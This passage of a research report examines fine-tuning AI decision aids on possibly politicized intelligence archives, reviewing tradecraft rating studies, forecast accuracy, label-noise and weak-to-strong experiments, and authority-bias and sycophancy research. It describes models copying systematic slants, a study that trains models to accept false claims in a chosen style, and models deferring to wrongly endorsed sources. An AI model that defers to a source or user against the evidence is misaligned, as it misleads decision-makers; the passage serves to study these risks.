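| 6. Argue clearly and logically | A main message with supporting and contrary evidence | How to argue, even for a wrong conclusion |
| 7. Explain change or consistency | A comparison with earlier assessments | When to revise a judgment, or how to repeat one |
| 8. Make accurate judgments | A clear claim, often with a time frame | Little about truth, since the outcome comes later |
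| 9. Use visual information | Charts and maps | Little about calibration |

Source descriptions could reduce source deference. If analysts gave less weight to a claim whenever its source had only indirect access or wanted something from Washington, a model trained on their work could learn to do the same. But if analysts added these descriptions and then ignored them when drawing conclusions, the model would learn to ignore them too.

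Stated assumptions may be even more useful because analysts must also explain what would follow if an assumption proved wrong. In the earlier example, the evidence supported a probability of 30% and an inherited assumption raised it to 60%. An assessment that gave both figures would let a developer train the model to answer with and without the assumption. But analysts can only state assumptions they notice, and before the Iraq war nearly every agency took for granted that Iraq had banned weapons. Analysts can also satisfy the requirement to consider alternatives by including a rival explanation that nobody believes.

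The duty to explain change or consistency helps a developer find where a judgment changed without comparing many documents. But most assessments of a slow-moving subject probably repeat the previous judgment. Suppose that 90 of 100 assessments in an archive keep the earlier judgment and 10 change it. A model that always repeated the last judgment would match the archive 90% of the time and miss every change, including the ones that mattered most to policymakers. Its answers would also look properly sourced, because it could cite the earlier assessments.

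The explanation for a changed judgment can also be misleading. Analysts must attribute the change to new information or different reasoning, so an analyst who changed a judgment under pressure would have to cite one of these instead. A model trained on such explanations would learn to give the same kinds of reasons.

### What a polished justification would fail

An analyst who knows that the president wants to hear that a weapons program exists could write the best possible case that it does and still earn high marks on most of the nine tradecraft standards. The assessment could describe its sources, use the likelihood scale correctly, label two assumptions, consider an alternative and include a good map.

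An assessment would fail the broader standards of objectivity and political independence if the analyst started from the conclusion. If the analyst left out contrary reporting, it would also fail the requirements to use all available sources and to acknowledge significant contrary information. But a reviewer would need the raw reporting to find the omission, and drafts or emails to find the motive. CIA reviewers, for example, praised the sourcing in the 2016 Russia assessment and found what it had left out only by looking beyond the text.

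The eighth tradecraft standard calls for the most accurate judgment possible from the information available at the time. The directive does not require anyone to check later what happened. In the rubric that officials use to rate assessments, a clear, unconditional judgment earns the top mark on this standard, even if it turns out to be wrong.

### How well raters agree

Ratings are of little use for sorting an archive if raters would disagree on them. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman) identifies consistent use of the standards as one of the assumptions behind ICD 203. *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019) questions whether the rating method is valid and whether raters should add the separate marks into an overall score.

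In a test of consistency at the University of Melbourne, fifteen people with experience marking essays trained together and then each rated the same 64 mock intelligence reports on eight of the nine standards. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.37 for a single rater, which is conventionally considered poor. It rose to 0.61 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen.

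The raters complained that the rubric rewarded "box-ticking". One recalled a report that scored very well even though it did not address the question. Another objected that an analyst who explained a probability badly could get a lower mark than one who gave no explanation. A model trained to earn high marks on this rubric might therefore learn to leave out its reasons.

These problems were simple and self-contained, and the raters had no stake in the answers. Officials who rate an assessment that their director has already condemned may agree closely because they know the director's opinion.

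The Defense Department's inspector general examined how four military intelligence organizations applied the analytic standards in ICD 203 and found that each had a program for doing so. But having a program does not show that its ratings identify accurate assessments.

### Whether rigorous assessments are more accurate

Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, tested whether more rigorous reports made more accurate forecasts. They collected 105 reports that trainee analysts in the Netherlands Armed Forces had written from open sources about real security questions. Two raters, who agreed well after several rounds of practice, scored the reports on seven of the US analytic standards. The researchers then searched news archives to check whether the predicted events had happened.

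Reports with higher total rigor scores made somewhat better forecasts. The correlation between rigor and the Brier score was −0.36, and lower Brier scores mean greater accuracy. Reports whose predictions succeeded were clearly more rigorous than those whose predictions failed. About a quarter of the reports gave a 50-50 forecast, and these were less rigorous than the successful ones. The predicted events happened in only 28% of the 50-50 cases, so many of these forecasts probably reflected an unwillingness to commit rather than a balanced situation.

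Sourcing, stated assumptions and alternatives showed no significant relationship with the Brier score. This is discouraging because these standards seem the most useful for exposing a slant, but it is not strong evidence that they are useless. The trainees applied them poorly, averaging 0.65 out of 3 for sourcing, and with so few good examples a real benefit would be hard to detect. The trainees also had no general or president pressing them for a particular answer. In an archive where some authors faced that pressure, the link between rigor and accuracy could be weaker, because they had a reason to make a bad judgment look rigorous.

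### Language models as raters

*Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) adapted the nine standards into a scorecard for AI systems, on which a person gave marks from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from an Air Force intelligence office, treats verifying a language model's compliance as an unsolved problem.

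Having a model do the rating instead would be cheap. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o score 55,463 written explanations of forecasts for about $400. The explanations came from a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm sponsored from 2011 to 2015. GPT-4o checked each explanation for 60 features, such as the use of base rates, confirmation bias and extreme confidence. The researchers combined its marks into one score and compared it with the forecasts' accuracy.

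The correlation between score and accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts, so the score accounted for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. It rose to 0.51 for forecasters who had answered at least ten questions, since good and bad luck partly cancel out over many forecasts. The score was much better at identifying poor work than the best work. For single forecasts, accuracy rose steeply across the bottom third of scores and then hardly changed. An agency could use such a model to catch careless drafts, but a polished argument for the wrong conclusion would probably fall in the range where the score barely predicts accuracy.

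On a subset of 5,190 explanations, human readers' ratings tracked the accuracy of single forecasts less closely than the model's did, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.23. The readers also gave much higher marks to longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. If managers also favor length when they approve drafts, preference training would teach a model to write at length. On a separate set of newer forecasts, however, people and the model were about equally good at judging single explanations.

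The explanations differ from finished intelligence, and half had 35 words or fewer. Karvetski and colleagues dropped ten features, including source credibility, levels of confidence and political preference, because they appeared in fewer than 1% of the explanations. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether a model can judge the features most relevant to politicization.

Rating nine standards separately may also be harder for a model than giving one overall mark. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) notes that models in several studies agreed more closely with human graders when they gave a single overall judgment. An assessment can also get a good rating without being useful. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a research review, found no paper that measured whether AI support had made people's decisions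 more accurate or better calibrated.

### Rules on documenting training data

The analytic standards govern what agencies publish, while a separate directive, ICD 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (ODNI, 2025), governs the AI they build, buy and use. It allows agencies to fine-tune models only on synthetic data or on data that they obtained and use lawfully. It also requires the intelligence agencies' chief data officer to set minimum standards for documenting training data, but specifies only that those standards must cover imputed, augmented and synthetic data.

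Congress had set the same minimum in 50 U.S.C. 3334m, *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. Imputed data fill in missing values, augmented data alter or expand existing examples, and synthetic data are artificially generated. An ordinary archive of analysts' assessments is none of these, so the statute doesn't require agencies to document it. ICD 505's wording is broad enough to include such an archive, but the directive doesn't specify what the documentation must contain.

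Some politicized labels might fall under the stricter minimum. If a developer recorded a bombed site as a confirmed threat because nobody could inspect it afterwards, that label would arguably be imputed. If the developer instead copied the agency's statement that the site was a threat, the label would count as an ordinary record, even though it would be just as uncertain whether the site had been a threat. Neither text requires the developer to note whether a label is an observed outcome or an institution's judgment.

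ICD 505 refers readers to ICD 203 on analytic bias. ICD 203 has rules for writing and reviewing assessments, but none for choosing which past assessments a model should learn from. An archive could consist entirely of assessments that passed review and still lean heavily toward one conclusion.

Other provisions would help if agencies carried them out well. ICD 505 requires a registry of models, periodic audits and, as far as practicable, a traceable link between the data a model uses and its output. Agencies must usually tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced what they receive. If that notice stayed attached to the material, a developer could keep a model's own drafts out of its next training set. The statute requires policies on when to retrain or retire a model because of its performance. An agency could apply these policies after withdrawing assessments, but only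 if it could show that the model had become less accurate.

In December 2025 Congress required testing standards proportionate to risk. The examples in the law are machine translation and recognizing objects in images, where people can usually check the answer soon afterwards. Congress also specified that the new provisions do not authorize intelligence officials to make a vendor alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". That clause doesn't prohibit an agency from fine-tuning a model on its own slanted records, which could have the same effect without anyone ordering it.

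### The Canadian forecasts

The best public evidence on the accuracy of real intelligence forecasts comes from Canada. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied reports by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit from March 2005 to December 2011. The internal versions gave numerical probabilities, which the unit removed before sending the reports to readers. Two experts from outside the division determined what had happened. On a shared sample of 50 forecasts, they agreed 90% of the time.

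| Judgments | Number |
|---|---|
| All judgments in the reports | 3,881 |
| Forecasts that did not depend on a condition | 2,315 |
| Those with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Those with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Those by a single analyst, with complete data | 1,514 |

The forecasts were very accurate, with about 94% on the correct side of 50%. Given a random pair of one event that happened and one that did not, there was a 94% chance that the analysts had assigned the first a higher probability. This ability to separate events from non-events is called discrimination. The average Brier score was 0.074, and the forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 24% for the Dutch trainees. The Brier score stayed below 0.10 when Mandel and Barnes added back the forecasts with unclear outcomes, and also when they separately added back those without numbers.

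Calibration was also good, and the remaining errors were mostly underconfidence. Events that analysts considered probable happened more often than forecast, and those they considered improbable happened less often. The average shortfall in confidence was 7.6 percentage points, and it was larger for harder questions and for questions that mattered more to policymakers.

A second study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), started with 3,622 forecasts and scored 2,013 that used verbal probabilities such as "likely". These were also accurate and underconfident. The study found no support for the idea that analysts had done well mainly because their questions were easy, and key judgments were as accurate as the other forecasts.

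Comparable US evidence is scarce. Manger and van der Weide note that the CIA studied the validity of its own estimates as early as the 1950s, but nobody appears to have published a similar scoring of recent US assessments. The closest large American source is the 2011–2015 tournament. Its forecasters were overconfident by about 3%, and training and teamwork reduced this to 1%. But they were a mixed group competing for accuracy, and their forecasts did not go through agency review.

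### What underconfidence implies

A model fine-tuned on the Canadian forecasts would probably learn to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones but hedge too much. These findings count against the assumption that institutional records teach a model to be overconfident. The result for important questions is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that high stakes alone produce exaggerated certainty.

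Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to several skeptical audiences. A simpler reason, noted in a Policy Options article, is that forecasters who are nearly always right have little room to be overconfident. But the desire to avoid criticism may make analysts less cautious when one reader matters more than the others and has already chosen an answer. Agreeing with that reader is then the analyst's safest course, as Prendergast's theory predicts.

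The Canadian sample may contain few such cases. A judgment can be important to policy without a leader having publicly committed to a conclusion, and Mandel and Barnes did not measure commitment. They also left out explanatory judgments, which made up a quarter of the total. The dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes was about what the tubes were for, and the Venezuela dispute was about who directed a gang. Neither was about a forecast, so similar Canadian judgments would not have been scored.

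Even if the sample did include some politicized forecasts, the average could hide them. If 95% of forecasts were underconfident by 10 points and 5% were overconfident by 38 points, the average would be 7.6 points of underconfidence, the same as the Canadian figure. A model that could recognize the topics or offices associated with the overconfident 5% might learn to hedge on routine questions and exaggerate on politically sensitive ones.

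The usual correction for underconfidence would then make politicized forecasts less accurate. Mandel and Barnes showed that moving probabilities away from 50% (from 75% to 90%, for example) cut the average calibration error from 12.7 points to 4.6. They warned other agencies not to copy the adjustment without first studying their own forecasts. Suppose honest 75% forecasts come true 90% of the time, while politicized ones come true only 35% of the time. The adjustment would make the honest forecasts perfectly calibrated but increase the error in the politicized ones from 40 points to 55. If more than about 14% of the 75% forecasts were politicized, the adjustment would worsen the average Brier score.

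## Experiments on calibration after training on flawed labels

The Canadian forecasts were mostly right, so a training set built from them would contain few wrong labels. In laboratory experiments, researchers can include as many wrong labels as they like. They start with correct labels and change some to wrong ones, or have a weak model write the labels and keep the correct answers for testing. These experiments use science questions, support tickets and factual claims instead of intelligence, but they let researchers separate random mistakes from mistakes that follow a pattern.

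### When a model outperforms its teacher

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested what a strong model learns from a weaker one. They fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. A copy of the large model trained on correct labels served as the ceiling. Their main measure was the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closed:

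Performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

Students almost always did better than their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its labels came from a teacher at roughly the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model. Students probably did better because they had already learned a good deal in pretraining, and the labels mainly served to identify the task. They recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

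The students often agreed with their teachers at a higher rate than the teachers were right, so they must also have copied some of their mistakes. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the gap recovered on the language questions. But finding that moment requires the correct answers, so an agency that tracked only how well its model reproduced the archive would not know when to stop.

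Burns and colleagues scored student models on both agreement with the teacher's labels and accuracy against the correct answers. These results concern accuracy, not confidence.

### Mistakes that a model can copy

An appendix to the same paper compares teachers that are equally accurate but make different kinds of mistakes. The researchers converted science questions into lists of numbers taken from inside a language model. They gave the teacher only the first part of each list and the student the whole list, so the student could reproduce the teacher's computation exactly. The student trained on this teacher's labels was hardly more accurate than the teacher. The researchers then flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the teacher's. A student trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

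They also randomly flipped some of the labels from a teacher that already made its own mistakes. The student recovered roughly the accuracy the teacher had before the flips, so training had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

A test with full fine-tuning supported the same conclusion. The researchers flipped the labels of the longest questions, keeping the overall error rate the same as the teacher's. Students learned this pattern much faster than they learned a weak model's ordinary mistakes.

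In the most extreme version, every question ended with the teacher's answer, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The gap recovered fell from around 0.2 on the original questions to 0.002. With a training method that rewards a student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046. The added text works much like an official's hints about the wanted answer, although it matched the label every time and an official's hints would be less reliable.

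Most politicized judgments probably resemble the mistakes that a student model can copy, because they tend to follow a pattern, such as raising a threat rating when a certain office asks. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues warn that models may imitate human teachers more easily because they learn from so much human writing. A single intervention, such as a general deleting one graph in Baghdad, is closer to random noise, and a model would be less likely to learn it.

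### What the student inherits

In November 2026, Li and Cai put this difference into a formula. For a simple linear student with a fixed set of features, the average squared error is

Student's error = floor + inherited part of the teacher's error

The floor is the error that would remain after training on perfect labels. The student has a lower error than its teacher only when it filters out more of the teacher's error than the floor adds.

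Suppose two offices write assessments with an average squared error of 0.10, and the floor is 0.02. The first office's mistakes are scattered, so the student filters out 0.08 of the error and inherits 0.02. Adding the floor brings the student's error to 0.04. The second office errs consistently in one direction, so the student filters out only 0.02 and inherits 0.08. Adding the floor brings its error to 0.10, the same as the office's.

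Ranking offices by accuracy can mislead a developer choosing training data. In simulations, the correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did.

The choice cannot be settled by studying the assessments alone. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the teachers give identical answers but the truth differs. A student trained on the first teacher's labels has an error 1 unit higher than the teacher's in one situation and 3 units lower in the other. Only verified answers can distinguish the two. The number needed depends on how many teachers there are, not on the size of the student. With m teachers and n verified answers, the expected increase in error from weighting the teachers badly is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n. However, a random sample of verified cases may entirely miss a rare subject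 such as clandestine weapons programs.

The theory measures error against the truth. It covers only linear students, and its experiments are synthetic, so it explains OpenAI's results but doesn't prove that fine-tuned language models must behave this way. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that a pretrained student can surpass its teacher under a compatible condition, which is that the teacher's systematic bias stays below a fixed limit.

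*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies teachers and data with systematic biases and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. This could backfire with a politicized archive, because a model that has learned the slant might be most confident where the slant is strongest.

### What wrong labels do to confidence

Wrong labels can make a model underconfident or overconfident, depending on how they are distributed. Suppose an archive contains 1,000 cases in which the right answer was plainly "no", but 200 are labeled "yes". If the wrong labels are scattered at random, a fully trained model gives every case a 20% probability of "yes". If the 200 are all the cases from one office that the model can recognize, it gives that office's cases a 100% probability and the others 0%.

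| | Wrong labels scattered at random | Wrong labels all from one office |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 80% |
| Average confidence in the chosen answer | 80% | 100% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The first model is underconfident and the second is overconfident, each by 20 points, so their expected calibration errors are identical. Only their accuracy and Brier scores show which archive did more harm.

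In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) measured both accuracy and confidence. They fine-tuned Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters that reads a message and gives a probability for each of several options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. A large language model had written the 2,818 training examples and the 1,065 test items. Khan and Misri then replaced some of the correct training labels with wrong ones. In the random version, the replacement could be any wrong option. In the patterned version, each option had a fixed replacement that the model already tended to confuse with it. For example, a login question would be labelled as a password question.

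| Training labels | Accuracy | Average confidence | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.9% | 93.5% | 0.070 |
| 10% wrong, random | 86.7% | 82.1% | 0.064 |
| 20% wrong, random | 83.5% | 71.2% | 0.131 |
| 40% wrong, random | 78.1% | 53.8% | 0.244 |
| 20% wrong, patterned | 79.4% | 72.2% | 0.089 |

At the same error rate, patterned mistakes in the labels reduced accuracy more than twice as much as random ones, but the calibration error was lower. Average confidence was about the same in both runs, and the less accurate model's accuracy happened to be closer to it. A developer who compared only calibration errors would therefore choose the less accurate model.

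Every model trained on wrong labels was underconfident, even when the mistakes followed a pattern. This fits the first column of the archive example, because the patterned mistakes always led to the same wrong option but affected messages at random. No run concentrated all the wrong labels in one recognizable group, as politicization might. The software also adjusted its confidence levels using a slice of the same corrupted labels, which may explain part of the underconfidence. Each result from training on wrong labels comes from a single run, and the test measures agreement with clean labels written by a language model, not with real outcomes.

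Larger models can also remain fairly accurate after training on data with a moderate amount of random error. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped positive and negative labels on customer reviews. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy against the correct labels fell by 2.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and by 3.7 points for the much smaller Qwen2. With 40% flipped, it fell by 9 and 37 points, respectively. The paper does not report calibration for these models. It also cites an earlier finding that BERT, an older language model, handled artificial noise well but did much worse with realistic mistakes that depended on the example.

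### Changing which false claims a model accepts

Training can shift a model's errors even if every label is correct. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) wanted a model that would accept more false claims worded in a chosen style but otherwise behave as before. They took 191,817 claims that people had checked against Wikipedia and used a language model to reword each in five styles. The authoritative style, for example, attributes a claim to "a widely recognized authority".

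The first experiment relabeled false claims in one style as true. The model began to accept claims far too readily, and its overall performance fell substantially. The second experiment kept the correct labels, but accepting a false claim in the chosen style counted only 30% as much during training as any other mistake. This is a little like an office whose reviewers correct most errors but are lenient with those that suit the leadership.

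The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three models per style, each trained on 15,000 examples. The figures are the average probability the model gave to false claims being true, compared with a model for which all mistakes counted equally.

| Style with the reduced penalty | False claims in that style | All false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | 56.9% → 62.2% | 53.2% → 58.5% |
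| Consensus | 61.8% → 63.6% | 53.2% → 54.8% |
| Prestige | 49.5% → 51.9% | 53.2% → 55.8% |
| Sensationalist | 43.1% → 46.4% | 53.2% → 56.6% |
| Emotional | 59.2% → 57.3% | 53.2% → 50.8% |
| Random selection of false claims | | 53.2% → 64.1% |

De Lima and colleagues describe the shifts as targeted, with some spillover. But in each row the change within the chosen style is almost the same as the change overall, so the model's credulity mostly rose or fell for all styles. A second model, Mistral-7B, moved in the opposite direction when the researchers reduced the penalty.

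The training left overall accuracy and confidence nearly unchanged, but both were poor to begin with. The Llama models scored about 54%, where guessing would give 50%, with an average confidence above 80%. Their stable calibration therefore means that they remained badly overconfident. The labels record whether claims are true, so the study measures accuracy against facts, but none of the claims are forecasts.

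Small shifts grew when the model's answers determined what it read next. In a simulation of 100 claims, accepting a claim led to similar claims, and accepting a false claim led only to other false claims. On a score that sums the log probabilities given to the correct answers, the model with the authoritative style fell 19.1 points behind the comparison model, compared with 4.5 points when claims arrived at random. The rule about false claims made some of this growth inevitable, but a decision aid that retrieves more documents to support its first guess could have a similar problem.

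### Calibration after fine-tuning on correct threat reports

Reports on hacking groups resemble national security intelligence more closely than support tickets do. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) used 350 such reports, which cover 86 groups and average about 3,000 words each. The models had to extract details from a report or supply details about a group from its name and description. The researchers fine-tuned on 70% of the material and tested on the rest. They measured calibration only for OpenAI's GPT-4o, using the probabilities it assigned to the words in its answers.

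The accuracy measure here is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of all right answers that it finds.

| Task and item | Calibration error before → after | F1 before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the campaign | 0.25 → 0.48 | 0.72 → 0.58 |
| Extract the group's name | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.87 → 0.68 |
| Extract software vulnerabilities | 0.28 → 0.18 | 0.76 → 0.70 |
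| Extract the method of attack | 0.13 → 0.27 | 0.62 → 0.67 |
| Supply the group's goals | 0.13 → 0.08 | 0.85 → 0.96 |
| Supply the type of group | 0.45 → 0.48 | 0.50 → 0.44 |
| Supply the country | 0.19 → 0.35 | 0.70 → 0.60 |
| Supply software vulnerabilities | 0.15 → 0.91 | 0.08 → 0.00 |
| Supply the methods of attack | 0.47 → 0.87 | 0.43 → 0.16 |

Fine-tuning worsened calibration for seven of the nine items. Mezzi and colleagues note the two exceptions, extracted vulnerabilities and groups' goals, but conclude that fine-tuning generally does not improve calibration and can harm it. The worst result came when the fine-tuned model had to supply vulnerabilities from memory. It got none right but was nearly certain of its answers. The model's calibration error doubled for extracting methods of attack, even though it became slightly more accurate at that task.

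The training answers came from a dataset that people had curated for correctness, so wrong labels are an unlikely cause. Repetition may be part of the explanation. When Khan and Misri trained on 143 clean examples for 54 passes instead of 4, accuracy rose by 1.9 points, which could be chance, while calibration error tripled from 0.067 to 0.206. An agency with few assessments on a narrow subject might also train on them many times. Overconfidence after fine-tuning is therefore not enough to show that an archive was politicized. A fair test would compare the model with a second one, fine-tuned in the same way on an equal number of sound assessments.

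The study measures agreement with labels. Readers can check whether a report mentions a vulnerability by looking at the text, but the country behind a hacking group is usually an intelligence judgment, so a model could match the dataset and still name the wrong government.

### Training a model to match stated probabilities

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, got a more encouraging result, but they studied a different meaning of calibration. They asked models for one random number from a named distribution, such as a bell curve with a given mean and spread, and checked whether repeated answers followed that distribution. They fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on 24 kinds of distribution and tested them on 12 others. The gap between the models' numbers and the target distribution shrank,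 typically by a factor of two to four.

One version of the training gave the model the full set of target probabilities. The other gave it only individual numbers drawn from that distribution and worked about as well. An archive also consists of individual answers, so this result supports the theory's prediction that a model can learn how often an institution says "yes" without being told the rate. If politicization raised that rate from 30% to 70%, better training of this kind would make the model match the 70% more closely.

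Arithmetic reasoning declined clearly after the training, and most models did worse on a combined test of general abilities. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.463 to 0.332 with one method and to 0.389 with the other, although Qwen3-14B improved from 0.682 to about 0.72. The researchers suspect that training on short, direct answers discouraged longer reasoning. An agency might therefore gain better-calibrated probabilities but lose some of the reasoning that its assessments depend on.

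Baldelli and colleagues say they did not study whether a model's confidence matches its knowledge. Their tests measure agreement with a distribution given in the prompt and include no events with checkable outcomes.

### Probabilities expressed in words

None of these experiments examined how fine-tuning changes a model's use of words such as "likely", which is how US assessments usually express probability. A model's confidence in its wording differs from the probability that the wording expresses. If a model assigns 90% to the word "likely" after "a coup is", that is the estimated probability that an analyst would write "likely" there, not the probability of a coup.

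Suppose analysts wrote "likely" in 60% of similar cases and "very likely" in the other 40%. A model that reproduced these rates would look perfectly calibrated when compared with the archive. Using the midpoints of the ICD 203 ranges, its average forecast would be 75.5%. If such events happened only 30% of the time, its forecasts would be 45.5 percentage points too high on average. A useful test would have to convert the words into percentages and compare them with outcomes.

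### How far the results carry over to politicized records

A model fine-tuned on a politicized archive would probably lose some of the analysts' random errors but keep any slant it could connect to an office, a subject or the wording of a question. This prediction has the strongest support, from both controlled experiments and theory. The model could therefore be more accurate than its archive on average but no more accurate on the questions where leaders had interfered.

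The direction of the calibration error is harder to predict. If leaders changed a minority of the clear-cut answers in a recognizable group of records, the model would tend to favor the right answer there, but with too little confidence. If they changed most of those answers, it would favor the wrong one, and its confidence would grow the more consistently they interfered. Repeated training on a small archive could add overconfidence in either case. None of these studies ran the experiment that would settle the question, which is to concentrate wrong labels in one recognizable group and measure calibration inside and outside it.

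Extending these results from artificial mistakes to politicized ones is also an inference. Unlike a flipped label, a politicized assessment gives reasons, cites sources and may have survived a review. Those reasons could make the error easier to learn, or could contain enough contrary evidence for a capable model to detect that the conclusion does not follow.

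## Experiments on deference to sources and agreement with users

A model can repeat a false claim because it defers to a source or because it agrees with the user (sycophancy). The experiments on wrong labels did not separate these two causes. Other researchers have separated them by keeping a wrong answer the same and changing who endorses it. Some of the studies below train models, while others only prompt finished models or examine their internal workings. The training studies are more direct evidence of what fine-tuning would do.

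### One wrong answer, two speakers

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with and without a note endorsing a wrong answer. One version credited the answer to "the verified source", and in the other the user claimed to be a domain expert and "pretty sure" of it. The researchers did not train any of the models.

In seven of the models, the verified-source note flipped 45% to 88% of the answers that were otherwise correct. It usually flipped more answers than the user's claim of expertise did, but OLMo-2 responded about equally to both notes, and Gemini-3.1-Pro gave no more wrong answers with either note than without one. In the five models with downloadable weights, a hedged suggestion flipped the fewest answers and a verified source the most, so the effect depends on how authoritative the note sounds.

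Rank has a similar effect. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, prompted three smaller models with medical licensing questions and attributed the same wrong hint to people at four stages of a medical career. On questions the models had answered correctly, a hint from a board-certified physician cut accuracy to 15% for Llama, 29% for Qwen and 34% for Gemma. Although nobody had told the models how to rank the four people, the hint did less damage with each step down in rank, and it had almost no effect when it came from a first-year student.

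Documents in an intelligence archive also differ in rank, and the higher-ranking document is not always the better one, as with the 1967 estimate of enemy strength in Vietnam.

Both experiments tested how models respond when someone endorses a wrong answer to a question the models could answer correctly on their own. Physicians and intelligence agencies often know things a model does not, so these percentages measure how much harm deference can do, not how often it would be a mistake in practice.

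### Removing one behavior and leaving the other

Kumar and Chopra then tested whether deference to a source and agreement with a user depend on the same internal signal. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for prompts with the wrong source note and subtracted the average for prompts without a note, which gave them a "source direction". They calculated a "user direction" in the same way. To remove a direction v, scaled to length 1, from an activation h, they computed

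h′ = h − (h · v)v

which deletes the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest. If both behaviors used a single signal, removing either direction should weaken both by similar amounts. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often each model gave the endorsed wrong answer.

| Model | Direction removed | Following the wrong source | Following the wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
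| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing each direction mainly affected the behavior it was meant to affect. In OLMo-3.1, removing the user direction did not change deference to the source, but removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did.

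The test was inconclusive for OLMo-2 because removing a third direction, which tracks the model's general assistant persona, reduced deference to the source as much as removing the source direction did. In Gemma-4, removing a similar authority direction only reduced how often the model followed the wrong source from 58.7% to 55.8%. The researchers could not examine the internals of the three closed models, so the evidence for separate signals comes from three other models.

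Even in those three, the source and user directions are nearly parallel. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction represents the fact that someone has endorsed an answer, and a small part represents who endorsed it. In a separate experiment, adding an authority direction derived from trivia questions made GPT-OSS give in to a persistent user in 91% of conversations, up from 39%. Deference to sources and agreement with users are therefore separable but related.

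Joswin and colleagues found no such general direction in their models. Adding the average effect of the physician's hint flipped at most 7% of answers, no better than adding a random direction. Adding the effect calculated separately for each question flipped 63% to 82%. The two studies used different models, questions and methods, so an agency could not assume either result holds for its system.

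### How a model can pass a sycophancy test and still defer

Suppose an agency tests its decision aid by having senior analysts insist on wrong answers, and the model does not give in. This result does not show how the model treats official records, though the agency might conclude that the model is safe from political pressure. Later, an analyst with no preferred answer asks a neutral question, and the model retrieves an old official assessment that a weapons program exists. There is no user to agree with, so the test does not help the agency predict whether the model will accept the assessment.

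The activation experiments support this concern. Removing the user direction from Qwen3.5 reduced agreement with the user by 42 points but deference to the source by only 11. When Kumar and Chopra put the wrong endorsement inside a block of retrieved documents, removing the source direction lowered compliance by 20 to 31 points, and removing the user direction had a smaller effect. They did not run a live retrieval system or train a model to resist users and then measure its deference to sources.

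A second test would therefore have to present the same claim as an official record, a press report and an unsigned note. Some of the claims should be true, because otherwise a model that ignored every document would get a perfect score.

### What each stage of training adds

An agency that fine-tunes a commercial model inherits the habits the model learned in earlier training. One of these can be sycophancy, which many researchers attribute to preference training because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Preference training usually follows pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

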